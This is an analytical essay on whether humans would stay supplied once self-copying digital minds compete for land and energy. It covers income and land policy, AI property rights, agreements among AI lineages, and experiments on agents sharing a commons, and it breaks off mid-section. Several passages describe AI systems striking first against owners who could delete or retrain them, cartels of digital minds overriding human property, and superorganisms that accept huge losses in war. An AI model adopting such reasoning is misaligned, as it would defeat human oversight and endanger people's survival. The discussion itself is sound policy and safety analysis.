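Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent AI systems would plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That may be true of each lineage, but it would not stop selection between lineages that planned differently. Suppose two equally large lineages own themselves, and each could grow 20% a month by reinvesting its whole surplus. One does so, while the other gives half of its surplus to people and grows 10% a month. The lineage that gives makes up 11% of the combined population after two years and about half a percent after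 five.

People would still be receiving more every month, because the generous lineage would be growing. This growth ends once digital minds have multiplied until they earn only their subsistence cost. With no surplus to share, a lineage that gave away 1% of its income might shrink by about 1% a month, halving in just under six years. A lineage that owned land could give away the rent without shrinking, but lineages that spent their rent on more land would gradually outbid it. Generous lineages could last only if something kept the others from outgrowing them, such as an agreement among digital minds to limit copying.

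## Which public rules would keep humans supplied?

As long as governments can enforce laws on digital minds and their owners, human survival need not depend on the generosity of any lineage. Korinek argues that the danger comes from inputs in fixed supply, and lists three responses: a regular subsistence income for humans, a "human reservation" of restricted property rights, and steering technological progress.

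### A guaranteed income

Paying 8.2 billion people $3 a day, the World Bank's extreme poverty line, would cost about $9 trillion a year, or roughly 5% of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries. That share would shrink as the economy grew. Korinek thinks "a small sliver" of the extra output from AI could compensate workers whose labour loses its value.

A publicly provided income protects people who have neither wages nor property. In Coles and Hammond's model, such an income keeps these people supplied, while cheaper food does not. It fails if the price of necessities rises faster than the income.

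Suppose a government pays everyone $10,000 a year. Each person needs $2,000 of that to rent the land used for their food and housing, and $4,000 for everything else. Rents rise 10% a year and other prices stay the same.

| How the government sets the income | When it becomes too small |
|---|---|
| $10,000 forever | In the 12th year |
| Rises with a consumer price index in which land is 10% of spending | In the 17th year |
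| Rises with land rents | Never |
| Gives each person the land itself, plus $4,000 | Never |

The price index fails because it tracks the spending of an average shopper, who spends a tenth of their budget on land, while land makes up a third of the cost of bare necessities. Cheaper gadgets would make this worse by holding the index down while rents kept rising.

People who hold the land they live on can stay fed however high rents rise. A right to a food or energy ration also protects them, but only if the government can supply it. A government that buys the food at market prices has to cover the rising cost itself, so it needs its own farmland or a tax that rises with rents. Paying people a fixed share of all land rent would also work, because 10% of the rent is always enough to rent 10% of the land.

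### Resources that nobody can sell

Reserving 0.2 hectares of cropland per person would take about 12% of the world's land outside Antarctica. Solar farms to supply everyone with today's average of 2.4 kilowatts would take another 1.5%. So about 14% of the land could cover food and energy at present levels, not counting pasture.

Reserving resources for people protects them from rising prices, but without a ban on sales, they could still lose those resources through overspending or bad advice. Native Americans lost much of their land without such a ban. From 1887, the United States divided many of their reservations into individual plots that owners could eventually sell, and sold much of the remaining land to settlers. By 1934, their holdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million.

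The ban forces owners to turn down good offers. In the earlier example of orbital electricity, a solar firm would pay up to $1,750 a year for one person's 0.2 hectares, which would rent for about $80 as cropland. If people could lease their land for a year at a time, they would get much of that gain and could take the land back if the rent no longer bought enough food.

A reservation can also fail because the state revokes it. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux, but Congress took the land in 1877, after prospectors found gold there. As reserved land becomes more valuable to others, its owners depend more on a government that has reasons to take it.

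### Steering technology

Governments could instead encourage machines that do not compete for what humans need, or preserve work that only humans can do. These correspond to the other two exceptions in Korinek's model.

Steering machines away from farmland could be cheap. If electricity cost 1 cent more per kilowatt-hour to generate in orbit than on cropland, an equal tax on electricity from cropland would remove solar firms' reason to outbid farmers. Government support for growing food in tanks would also help by reducing how much land people need.

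Preserving human jobs costs more. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest the law could forbid AI systems from getting better at certain tasks where humans still have the advantage. They acknowledge this would limit what humans could gain from trading with AI. If a human costs $150 a day and a digital worker could do the job for $2, the rule costs $148 a day, and any country that ignores it pays only $2.

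### Tax the copies or the land?

Hanson proposed in 1994 that politicians tax uploads and their copies instead of banning them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. The bioethicist James Hughes criticised him for treating redistribution as a grudging concession, and preferred a basic income and rules to slow the transition. In their 2006 email debate, Hanson and Hughes disagreed about who counts as poor. Hanson pointed out that a tax on copies takes from uploads living at subsistence and gives to humans with much higher incomes. He also thought that keeping upload wages far above the cost of making another upload would mean preventing most potential uploads from existing.

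Korinek's worked example shows how such a tax compares with a tax on land. The human population stays at 1, and humans own all the land, though some own none. A machine costs 0.1 to run.

| | Machines | Output | Rent left to landowners | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 295 | 44.4 | 14.8 | 0 |
| Tax of 0.1 per machine | 36 | 11.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Tax of 25% on rent | 295 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 3.7 |

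Both taxes raise more than three times what the humans need to survive. But the tax on machines cuts output by three quarters, because firms run far fewer of them. The tax on rent leaves output unchanged, because it does not reduce the amount of land. Even if machines own the land, a 10% tax on their rent, paid to humans, would give humans as much as owning 10% of the land. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* likewise concludes that, under plausible conditions, taxes that do not distort production could compensate the losers.

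The case for taxing copies is stronger if a large digital population is itself dangerous, for example because it could outvote or overpower humans. In the example, the tax also doubles the wage, but only to 0.2, a fifth of what a human needs.

### Which policies survive full automation?

Growiec and colleagues compare redistributive policies under different assumptions about how much AI can do. They find that the most effective policy is universal basic capital, which gives everyone an equal stake in firms or their profits. People must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. A basic income also works if it rises with capital income and a tax on capital pays for it.

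| Scenario | Without new policies | The survey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Inequality rises, then falls back towards its old level | Basic capital and capital taxes reduce it most |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | The same, but the rise may last longer | The same |
| AI does all essential tasks | Nearly all income goes to owners of hardware and other physical capital | Only policies aimed at that capital do much |
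| AI systems also control their own earnings | The human share of the economy shrinks towards zero | The outcome depends on what the AI systems want |
| AI systems ignore human property rights | AI systems decide what humans receive | Redistribution is irrelevant |

A tax on the tokens that AI models process might help at first, but it would help less as software becomes plentiful and hardware becomes the scarce input, because software's share of income would fall towards zero. A consumption tax could help during the transition, but it would miss much of the economy if AI systems used output for purposes other than human consumption.

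The survey also covers a proposal from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Governments would cap the production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build them, and pay everyone a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues consider this equivalent to a capital tax with a basic income, but harder to evade because firms pay before they build. In the Malthusian case, the cap would also directly limit the number of digital minds.

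These verdicts concern inequality, not survival, and the survey's model leaves out land and energy. Growiec and colleagues expect taxes on land and energy to reduce inequality less reliably than a capital tax, partly because natural resources earn less than 5% of income. Even taking all of that income would barely provide $3 a day per person. But if land became scarce enough to threaten people's food supply, its share of income would rise, so a land tax would raise the most money when people needed it most. A fund that held only shares in AI firms might not keep up with land prices, so it would be safer if it also owned land.

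### Should AI systems own property?

In Korinek's model, humans are safe no matter how productive machines become, as long as machines own nothing and humans keep all the rent. Salib and Goldstein are worried about violence, so they want AI systems to have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. An AI system whose owner can delete or retrain it has a reason to strike first, and humans who expect this have a reason to do the same.

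They illustrate this with a game in which a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and nothing to the victim. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Attacking is therefore better whatever the other side does. Contracts let the two sides trade, and each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than it would have from a successful attack.

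That calculation values a deal in the distant future as much as one today. If each deal were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, less than the value of attacking. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting generally just means more deals are needed, but in this case no number would be enough. Trade keeps the peace only if the deals are valuable or frequent enough, or the AI systems are very patient.

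Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that AI systems short of chips would hire people, since people can live without chips. But if AI systems were short of energy, they would do better to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". This second case is very close to the Malthusian scenario, so the argument for AI rights is weakest there.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the same rights. It argues that AI systems with their own goals will shirk, as serfs did, if their owners take everything they produce. It cites an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's output by nearly 18%. Even if free AI systems consumed half of all resources, the article argues, humans would eventually be better off, because faster growth would make output more than twice what it would otherwise have been. Output would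 reach that doubling in about 18 years if growth rose from 25% to 30% a year. But growth cannot double the amount of land, so humans with half of all income could still afford only about half as much land as before. To address inequality, the article proposes taxing large fortunes, including those of AI systems.

Korinek assumes that machines work equally well whether or not they are paid, and that they respect human property. Salib and Goldstein instead assume that AI systems have goals of their own, can threaten humans, and still want something humans can offer. An AI system trained to want only to finish its task would fit Korinek's assumptions better.

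A reader commenting on a LessWrong post also called *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. One of the authors replied that it depends largely on whether humans keep an advantage in producing some goods. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns that once an AI system manages someone else's property, the line between managing and owning it can quickly disappear.

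*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein, arguing that an AI should have an inalienable right to its own weights (the numbers that define a trained model) and to the computing power it needs to exist. If every copy had that right, anyone could create new claims on energy by copying a file. Ten million digital workers at 108 watts each would use about a gigawatt. If their number doubled every six months, in about seven years they would be entitled to as much energy as humanity uses today.

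Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) adds that the law could allow people to shut down an AI system that has rights, provided they follow due process. That would help against a dangerous system, but not against one that had merely outbid a family for land, because it would have done nothing wrong.

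Limited rights could largely address both concerns. AI systems might keep their wages and own chips, but not own farmland, homes or water rights. In Korinek's model, humans are equally well off whether or not machines keep their wages, as long as humans receive the rent. Without a limit on copying, though, AI systems' wages would fall to the cost of running them, and they would have little to gain from keeping the peace. A limit would leave them with a surplus worth protecting and slow the growth in demand for land.

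*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a legal form that could enforce such limits, the "A-corp", which is a company that humans own and AI systems run. A public registry would record which kinds of assets each AI system may trade and how much it may spend. An AI system that copied itself would have to share the company's assets with the copy, so copying would no longer create a new claim on resources.

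A registry could keep A-corps from buying farmland, but their human owners could still buy it for a data centre. To protect tenants, the law would have to restrict how the land is used, whoever owns it.

### Would a generous country fall behind?

A country that reserves land for humans gives up whatever digital minds could have produced there. If it reserves a share ρ of its land, and natural resources earn a share c of output, it loses roughly

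$$1-(1-\rho)^{c}$$

of its output. With 14% of the land reserved and a resource share of 5%, the loss is about 0.8%. The loss grows as digital minds multiply to fill the available land. Eventually, a country with 14% less land for them would support about 14% fewer of them and produce about 14% less. Even this somewhat overstates the handicap, because the reserved land still produces food and energy.

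Paying for human consumption could cost a country more than reserving land, because a rival could reinvest the money instead. Suppose growth is proportional to the share of output a country reinvests, and a rival that reinvests everything grows 30% a year.

| Share of output that humans consume | Growth per year | Years until the country is half the rival's size |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.7% | 300 |
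| 5% | 28.5% | 60 |
| 20% | 24% | 15 |
| 50% | 15% | 6 |

These figures assume that human consumption grows with the economy. If humans instead needed a fixed amount equal to 5% of today's output, the country's economy would never be more than about 5% smaller than its rival's, a delay of about ten weeks. Keeping people alive is therefore only a small handicap, unlike giving them half of all output. The comparison also assumes an extreme rival that spends nothing on humans, whereas any country whose citizens still had money or votes would spend something on them.

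A handicap of a few percent matters little to countries that trade peacefully. Canada, for example, trades peacefully with the United States, though its economy is less than a tenth the size. A ten-week delay could matter if it determined which country first built a decisive weapon, and a gap that kept widening would eventually matter to any country that had to defend itself.

Crowded countries would face a harder choice. At world-average yields, growing a grain-only diet for Bangladesh's roughly 175 million people would take about 10 million of its 13 million hectares. Reserving 80% of the land would reduce output by about 8% at today's resource share, but would eliminate most of the output once digital minds filled the remaining land. Bangladesh could import food instead, but would then depend on foreign prices.

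Taxes can widen the gap if firms move to avoid them. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect capital taxes to need international coordination, and mention a proposal to base firms' contributions to a public fund on their sales within the country. Land cannot move, and a tax on its rent falls on the owner, so a data centre would pay the same rent with or without the tax. A country without AI firms could also tax land rent, but the tax might raise little money where land is cheap. Korinek notes that there are no well-established institutions for large-scale redistribution between countries, so poor countries could not count on a share of profits made elsewhere.

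If rival countries all agreed by treaty to reserve the same share of their land for growing food, none would fall behind the others by doing so. Such a treaty would be easier to check than a limit on copying digital minds, because satellite images can show whether a field still grows food but not how many minds a data centre is running.

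## What would digital minds have to agree on?

A treaty between governments protects people only while governments can make digital minds and their owners obey it. If lineages of digital minds came to control their own copying and most of the world's resources, they would have to make and keep the agreement themselves. That could be hard even if every lineage wanted humans to survive.

### A game with ten lineages

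Suppose ten lineages of equal size all like having humans in the world, and each can spend 1 unit of resources a year on keeping humans supplied. Each unit spent is worth 0.3 to every lineage, including the one that spent it, so it produces 3 units of value in total but only 0.3 for the lineage that spent it.

| Other lineages that pay | Payoff for paying | Payoff for not paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
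| 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 2.7 |

A lineage is 0.7 better off not paying, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, each gets 0 instead of 2, and humans get nothing. Bostrom describes the same free-rider problem. A million people might all want the things they value to survive into the far future, but each knows that their own contribution makes almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else.

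Goodwill would be enough if one lineage cared much more than the rest. A lineage that valued each unit at 1.2 would contribute regardless of what the others did, so humans might need only one rich patron. But the patron would grow more slowly than the lineages that contributed nothing, and according to models of selection, its share of resources would shrink. Bostrom adds that generous groups may foresee this and give less long before others overtake them.

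Repeating the game helps more. Each lineage could promise to contribute for as long as all the others do. One that stopped would gain 0.7 this year and lose 2 in every later year, so it would keep contributing even if it valued next year only 26% as much as this one. But the others would be punishing a cheat by letting humans starve, and lineages that liked humans would hesitate to do that. A cheat could count on their hesitation, so the punishment has to fall on the cheat instead of on humans.

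### The minimum terms

An agreement that kept humans alive would need at least five terms: a limit on copying or on claims to resources, a protected share for humans, a way to detect cheating, a punishment for it, and rules that bind newcomers.

If copying has no limit, a fund that everyone can draw on will run out. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply this to a universal basic income. Suppose a fund large enough for 10 billion people to subsist on pays equal shares to 8 billion humans and a million digital minds. If the number of digital minds doubles every month, after eleven months each share will be too small for a human to live on. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone making a copy might have to post a bond large enough to support it, or obtain a permit under a quota. Copies might also have to share their creator's vote.

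*Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's later book, includes a similar proposal. Each lineage would count as one "citizen unit", with a fixed number of votes and a duty to support its own copies. This would protect public funds and elections, but not land. A self-supporting lineage will still add copies as long as each one earns more than it costs, and those copies will bid for farmland.

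Besides limiting the number of copies, the agreement has to reserve physical resources for humans, such as land, water and sunlight, however many digital minds there are. A limit on copies would not be enough because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, a digital mind can use more hardware to think faster. A lineage limited to a million copies could run each of them a thousand times faster and need roughly a thousand times the energy.

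The less likely cheating is to be detected, the larger the penalty has to be. In the ten-lineage game, a cheat gains 0.7 a year, so if inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, the penalty has to be more than 7 to deter anyone. Detection and punishment also have to be quick. Suppose a cheat starts with 1% of all resources and grows 20% a month while the others grow 10%. It will have as much as all the others combined in about four and a half years, and by then it may be too strong to punish.

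An agreement among existing lineages does not automatically bind new ones. Exact copying solves only part of this problem. Bostrom notes that new kinds of mind can also arise when existing minds learn, add abilities or combine parts of each other. For a civilisation spreading through space, he suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the law and to pass that desire on, with checks that improve until the chance of defection approaches zero.

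How fast each new colony's risk of defecting approaches zero matters. If every new colony had a fixed one-in-a-million chance of defecting, the chance that none had done so would be 37% after a million colonies and about 0.005% after ten million. Even a falling risk may not be enough. If the risk were one in a thousand for the thousandth colony, one in a million for the millionth, and so on, some colony would still eventually defect, so the checks have to improve faster than that.

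People have made agreements with most of these terms without a ruler to enforce them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, responded to overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with each other. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved one place along every day. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. But digital minds that cheated by copying themselves might multiply a thousandfold in a season, far faster than a cheating fisher could add boats.

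### Does the agreement have to be a world government?

Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level, could stop selection from removing what people value. Preventing every dangerous new kind of mind from arising would require a static society that allowed no experiments. The alternative is to change the incentives, for example by taxing the most ruthlessly efficient minds and subsidising the ones people value. But a country that did this alone would make itself less productive than its rivals. It would stop selection among minds inside its borders but still face selection among countries.

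His claim is less demanding than it sounds, because he defines a singleton very broadly. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful machine, but also a stable alliance or a moral code with some means of enforcement. By that definition, ten lineages that kept to all five terms and had no outside rivals would already be a singleton. His argument implies that the agreement has to cover everyone who could outgrow its members, not that one authority must run everything.

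Participants in the reading-group discussion reached much the same conclusion. One imagined a force that could stop lineages from robbing each other. Another replied that any legal system can work once somebody has a monopoly on force, and that such a monopoly is itself a singleton.

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers usually won when the two fought over territory. Assadi thinks three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or weapons and geography that favour defence so strongly that a group can safely ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands,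 for example, kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them.

If competition decides the outcome whenever all three are missing, then

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no world government}) \times P(\text{no coordination}) \times P(\text{no defensive advantage})$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Assadi does not supply numbers. Someone who put all three at 60% would get at least 22%. To get below 1%, they would have to put each at about 21%, which means being nearly 80% confident in every safeguard even after the others had failed.

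This is a good argument against complacency, but it does not give the probability of human extinction. An evolutionary future could still contain humans, and Assadi deliberately leaves open whether it would be good or bad. His third safeguard requires the least from digital minds, because humans who could defend the land they live on with few resources would not need anyone else's agreement.

### Races for unclaimed resources

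It is hardest to keep an agreement where nobody yet owns the resources. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who spread from star to star. Whoever arrives first gets the site, and nobody can enforce a claim to a site that is still empty. Each colony builds up resources, launches probes and hopes that some of them survive to found new colonies. The number of successful new colonies per old one is

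$$G = \frac{R}{C \times A}$$

where R is the resources the colony has built up, C is the cost of a probe, and A is the number of probes it must launch for one to survive.

Suppose a colony has a million units of resources, building a probe takes 1,000, and one probe in 1,000 survives. The colony launches 1,000 probes and founds one new colony. If one in 500 survived, the colony would found two. Some colonists could then launch earlier or fly faster, lose more probes, and still avoid dying out. They would pull ahead and become the new front. Hanson shows that this continues until, on average, only one probe from each colony at the front survives, by which point colonists there have used every spare resource for speed.

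A lineage that set aside 1% of its resources for people would launch 990 probes instead of 1,000. If it kept up with the front, the number of its colonies there would fall to 37% of the original after 100 generations. It could avoid this by travelling more slowly, but then others would reach the empty sites first. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire burning through a commons.

However, the race is for empty sites, so it does not imply that anyone would come back to take Earth from people who could defend it. Hanson also leaves agreements between colonies for later work. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), he considers when such an agreement would still be possible. While the economy around Earth is growing quickly, people there can send richer and better-equipped forces after colonists who break the rules. Once its growth slows, the fastest colonists are soon too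 far away to threaten or reward, so the agreement has to be in place before they leave.

Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants. But the deadline for agreement could apply much closer to Earth. A rule about who may collect sunlight in the inner solar system would be easier to negotiate before anyone had built much there.

### The cost of keeping humans alive

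The strongest objection to all this is that kindness may put a lineage at almost no disadvantage. Assadi credits an early version, from 2012, to the researcher Carl Shulman. In it, a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy people expands as fast as it can and creates them only once the race is over. Its probes must carry instructions for what to do later, but these take up very little room. If the extra weight slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end before such a small difference can add up.

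Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, gives a more general version of this argument. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whether they want to fill it with happy people or with copies of themselves. Selection therefore favours patient agents, largely regardless of what they want. Christiano thinks selection has looked different so far because animals do not plan that far ahead and parents cannot reliably pass on their values. Digital minds might be able to plan that far ahead and pass on their values reliably.

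One reader objected that competition might change people's values before anyone could build minds that keep those values. Christiano agreed that values could shift during the transition to machine intelligence. He expected people to handle this, though his confidence was above 50% but short of 90%. The reader also suggested that minds built to keep their values might be less efficient than other designs and lose to them.

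Humans alive today face a bigger difficulty. A lineage can postpone creating happy people for a billion years, but people who already exist need food during the race. Their survival depends on how many resources it takes to support them.

Suppose a lineage spends 1% of its growth on humans while an equally large rival spends nothing. After the rival has doubled n times, the lineage's size relative to the rival is

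$$2^{-0.01n}$$

A lineage that pays 1% of its growth every year takes 100 doublings to fall to half the wealth of a rival that pays nothing. If it instead pays a fixed sum each year, equal to 1% of its growth at the start, it never falls more than 1% behind, because the payment shrinks relative to its growing wealth.

| Times the rival has doubled | Relative size if humans get 1% of growth | Relative size if humans get a fixed sum |
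|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 99% |
| 44 | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99% |

An economy that started with humanity's present energy use would need the Sun's entire output after 44 doublings. By then, a lineage that kept giving away 1% of its growth would still be about three quarters of its rival's size. Over that range, supporting humans is too small a handicap to decide who wins unless the competitors are almost exactly matched.

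This reply is strong while the economy is growing but much weaker once growth stops, because a lineage living at subsistence has nothing to spare. Before then, the lineage would have to secure the land or energy that humans need, and it would have to be able to defend those resources afterward.

The sum also stays fixed only if the price of what humans need does not rise with the economy. If digital minds filled the Earth and stayed there, giving up the 14% of the land that humans need would remain a substantial sacrifice. But for an economy that spanned the solar system, the sunlight that reaches Earth would be a tiny fraction of the sunlight available. Whether humans need only a negligible share of resources therefore depends heavily on whether digital minds can expand beyond Earth before they run short of land.

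There is also disagreement about what counts as success. Bostrom accepts that the minds people value might survive without declining in number while their share of the world's wealth fell towards zero. He would still call this a disaster, because nearly all the resources would go to worse purposes. But it would count as success if the goal were only human survival.

### What could make agreement easier

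Digital minds may be much better than people at keeping agreements. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion to serve the group's aims. The members start with the same loyalties because they are copies of the same tested mind. Experience might change them, but each copy works only briefly before a fresh one replaces it.

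Shulman expects competition to favour such groups because they get more work out of the same hardware. They can save a worker's state when it is most alert, copy it for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. They can also train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best. Near subsistence, even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for hardware.

Merging into superorganisms would leave fewer parties to negotiate. In the ten-lineage game, each unit spent on humans produces 3 units of value shared among ten, so a lineage gets back only 0.3 for every unit it spends. If the lineages merged into two with the same tastes, each would get back 1.5 and would contribute without an agreement. Ten billion independent digital minds would face a far worse free-rider problem than two superorganisms.

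Shulman also describes how rival superorganisms could inspect each other. A monitoring team would contain copies from every lineage and run inside a program whose code anyone could read. All members would see the same evidence, and any of them could raise the alarm. Their messages to the outside would be short and public, which would make it hard to smuggle out secrets. The team would regularly return to an earlier saved state and forget what it had seen, so a country could let inspectors in without giving away its defences.

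Assadi lists other ways to make parties keep an agreement. They could place large sums in escrow and lose them if they cheated. Bostrom and Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce a deal automatically. Some writers also expect AI systems to show each other their code as proof that they will keep a promise.

Assadi is not convinced by that last idea. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more from each other's code than from a brain scan. Readable code can also be deceptive. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write inspection software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty that looked legitimate but gave false results. The winning program could mistake an object with very little fissile material for a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Nobody knows whether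 better technology will help inspectors or cheats more.

Agreement would be easier still if digital minds wanted the same things. Assadi considers whether better evidence or longer reflection would bring their values together, and whether great wealth would leave less to fight over, since a rich person gains little from another dollar. But the wealth argument relies on human psychology, and it would not apply to a lineage that always wanted more copies.

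### A cartel without humans

Everything that helps digital minds cooperate would also help them cooperate against humans. They would not even need to break the law.

In the invented country from the start of this report, competition among digital workers raises the rent on the land from 100 to 1,000, which drives human tenants off the land but makes human landowners rich. If the 100 humans owned all the land, they could produce 200 by working it themselves, so digital workers who agreed not to bid against each other would only have to offer slightly more than 200. The digital workers would keep nearly 800 that competition would have given to the owners. The humans would still have about twice what they needed to live, but they would have lost most of their margin of safety.

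A cartel could go further and stop enforcing human property rights. Shulman warns that superorganisms make a singleton more likely, including one with terrible values. Identical, regularly refreshed copies could staff an entire army and police force, with one officer for every other resident, and enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

The threat of retaliation might not restrain a superorganism of copied minds. Shulman imagines two powers that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, but would lose 90% of their own population in the retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism might regard it much like the routine deletion and replacement of copies, since it could use the conquered resources to run new ones.

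Humans would therefore want to be founding members of any agreement, while digital minds still needed them. Bostrom suggests this might happen even in a war, because rival coalitions would bid for allies and some of the weaker parties would strike a deal with the eventual winner. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently, the winner would have to honour that deal even after it no longer needed its allies. Humans might find it harder to get such a promise, because they could not easily offer a binding one in return.

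### Why kind minds might still let humans die out

In the ten-lineage game, every lineage preferred a world with humans in it. Shulman and Bostrom give a reason even benevolent digital minds might not share that preference. If digital minds can be conscious or have interests that matter morally, they may get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. They might need less to live on, feel more pleasure and less pain, or have wishes that are easier to satisfy.

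Suppose, as in an example from Shulman and Bostrom, that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year. That is 120 times as much life for the same energy. If the lives were equally good, a mind that wanted only to maximise total welfare would give the energy to the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism would transfer everything to the most efficient beneficiaries and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. Better cooperation between minds with this view would only bring that about sooner.

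More ordinary principles can have a similar effect. A society that gives everyone an equal income, an equal vote and the freedom to reproduce looks fair to most people. But if it includes digital minds that can copy themselves in seconds, human incomes fall below subsistence and human voters become a tiny minority. To avoid this, the society would have to restrict copying or treat humans as a special case, and both are hard to reconcile with equality.

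Many moral theories hold that people may keep what they own even if someone else would benefit more from it. Some hold that there is no duty to create new happy beings. That would be a reason not to make digital minds, but it is little help once they exist. People may also owe more to their own communities than to strangers. Shulman and Bostrom observe that this may not favour humans for long, because someone may have closer ties to a digital colleague than to a person on another continent.

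Shulman and Bostrom put more weight on compromise. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Judged by total welfare, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. They think it could also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because the economy would be so much larger. Someone unsure which moral theory is right should find the split very attractive.

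The effect of this compromise again depends heavily on the size of the economy. One ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is about 300,000 times the sunlight that Earth absorbs, enough for any likely human population. One ten-thousandth of Earth's land outside Antarctica is about 1.4 million hectares. At 0.2 hectares per person, that would feed roughly 7 million people, less than a thousandth of the present population, so the same compromise would be catastrophic for humans on a crowded Earth.

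The split also has to last. Once digital minds hold 99.99%, the remaining 0.01% may still look like a waste to those who care only about total welfare. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the split and to design their successors to want the same. They ask whether shaping a mind's wishes this way would be wrong, as many people would think engineering an obedient child is. They answer that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that a mild wish to respect humans need not cause it inner conflict.

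Digital minds may also have a selfish reason to keep the agreement. Today's most efficient model is likely to be obsolete within a few years, and it will need more resources than its successors for the same work or welfare. A rule that lets efficient minds take from inefficient ones would soon let those successors take from it. Older digital minds, like humans, would therefore benefit from a rule that protects everyone's minimum. This would protect humans only to the extent that digital minds care about their own survival. Members of a superorganism might not, since they accept deletion as part of the job.

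## How well do AI agents share resources today?

Researchers have run many small experiments in which several AI agents draw on one limited resource, usually a stock that regrows if they hold back and collapses if they take too much. These experiments are a stand-in for negotiations over land between lineages of digital minds, which nobody can observe yet.

### The fishery test

The best-known test is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

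The agents can each catch 10 tons a month from a full lake, or 120 tons over the year. If each takes 12 tons a month instead, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when they empty it, and each ends up with 32 tons. An agent can still gain by cheating. If one takes 15 tons while the rest take 10, the next month starts with 90 tons, and the group must catch 10 tons less than usual to refill the lake. If they share that cut equally, the cheat gives up 2 tons after gaining 5.

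Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Most of the others rarely or never lasted the year, and the smallest models usually exhausted the stock in the first month. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount also helped, which suggests that some failures came from poor foresight rather than greed. When a newcomer who cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%.

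These models are now well out of date. Newer ones do better when there is plenty to share, but scarcity still defeats them.

### When there is not enough

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) tested three small models, from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In each test, four copies of one model drew energy from a shared reserve that refilled itself. The copies could not communicate, and they were instructed to keep their own electricity supply going. All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed energy, but overdrew it when they needed 10% or 20% more. At 20%, the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest within five to seven rounds, leaving the same agents with less energy later.

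Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents would have preserved the reserve if they valued the next round 95% as much as the current one. The models behaved as if they valued the next round much less than that, so selfishness alone does not explain why they failed to preserve the reserve.

The agents in GovSim lose only points when the fish run out. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) added a subsistence cost. Each of five agents needs 7 units of fish a round, and an agent that cannot cover this from its catch or savings leaves the game for good. In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them. The table gives the share of runs in which all five agents survived all 12 rounds, across eight models.

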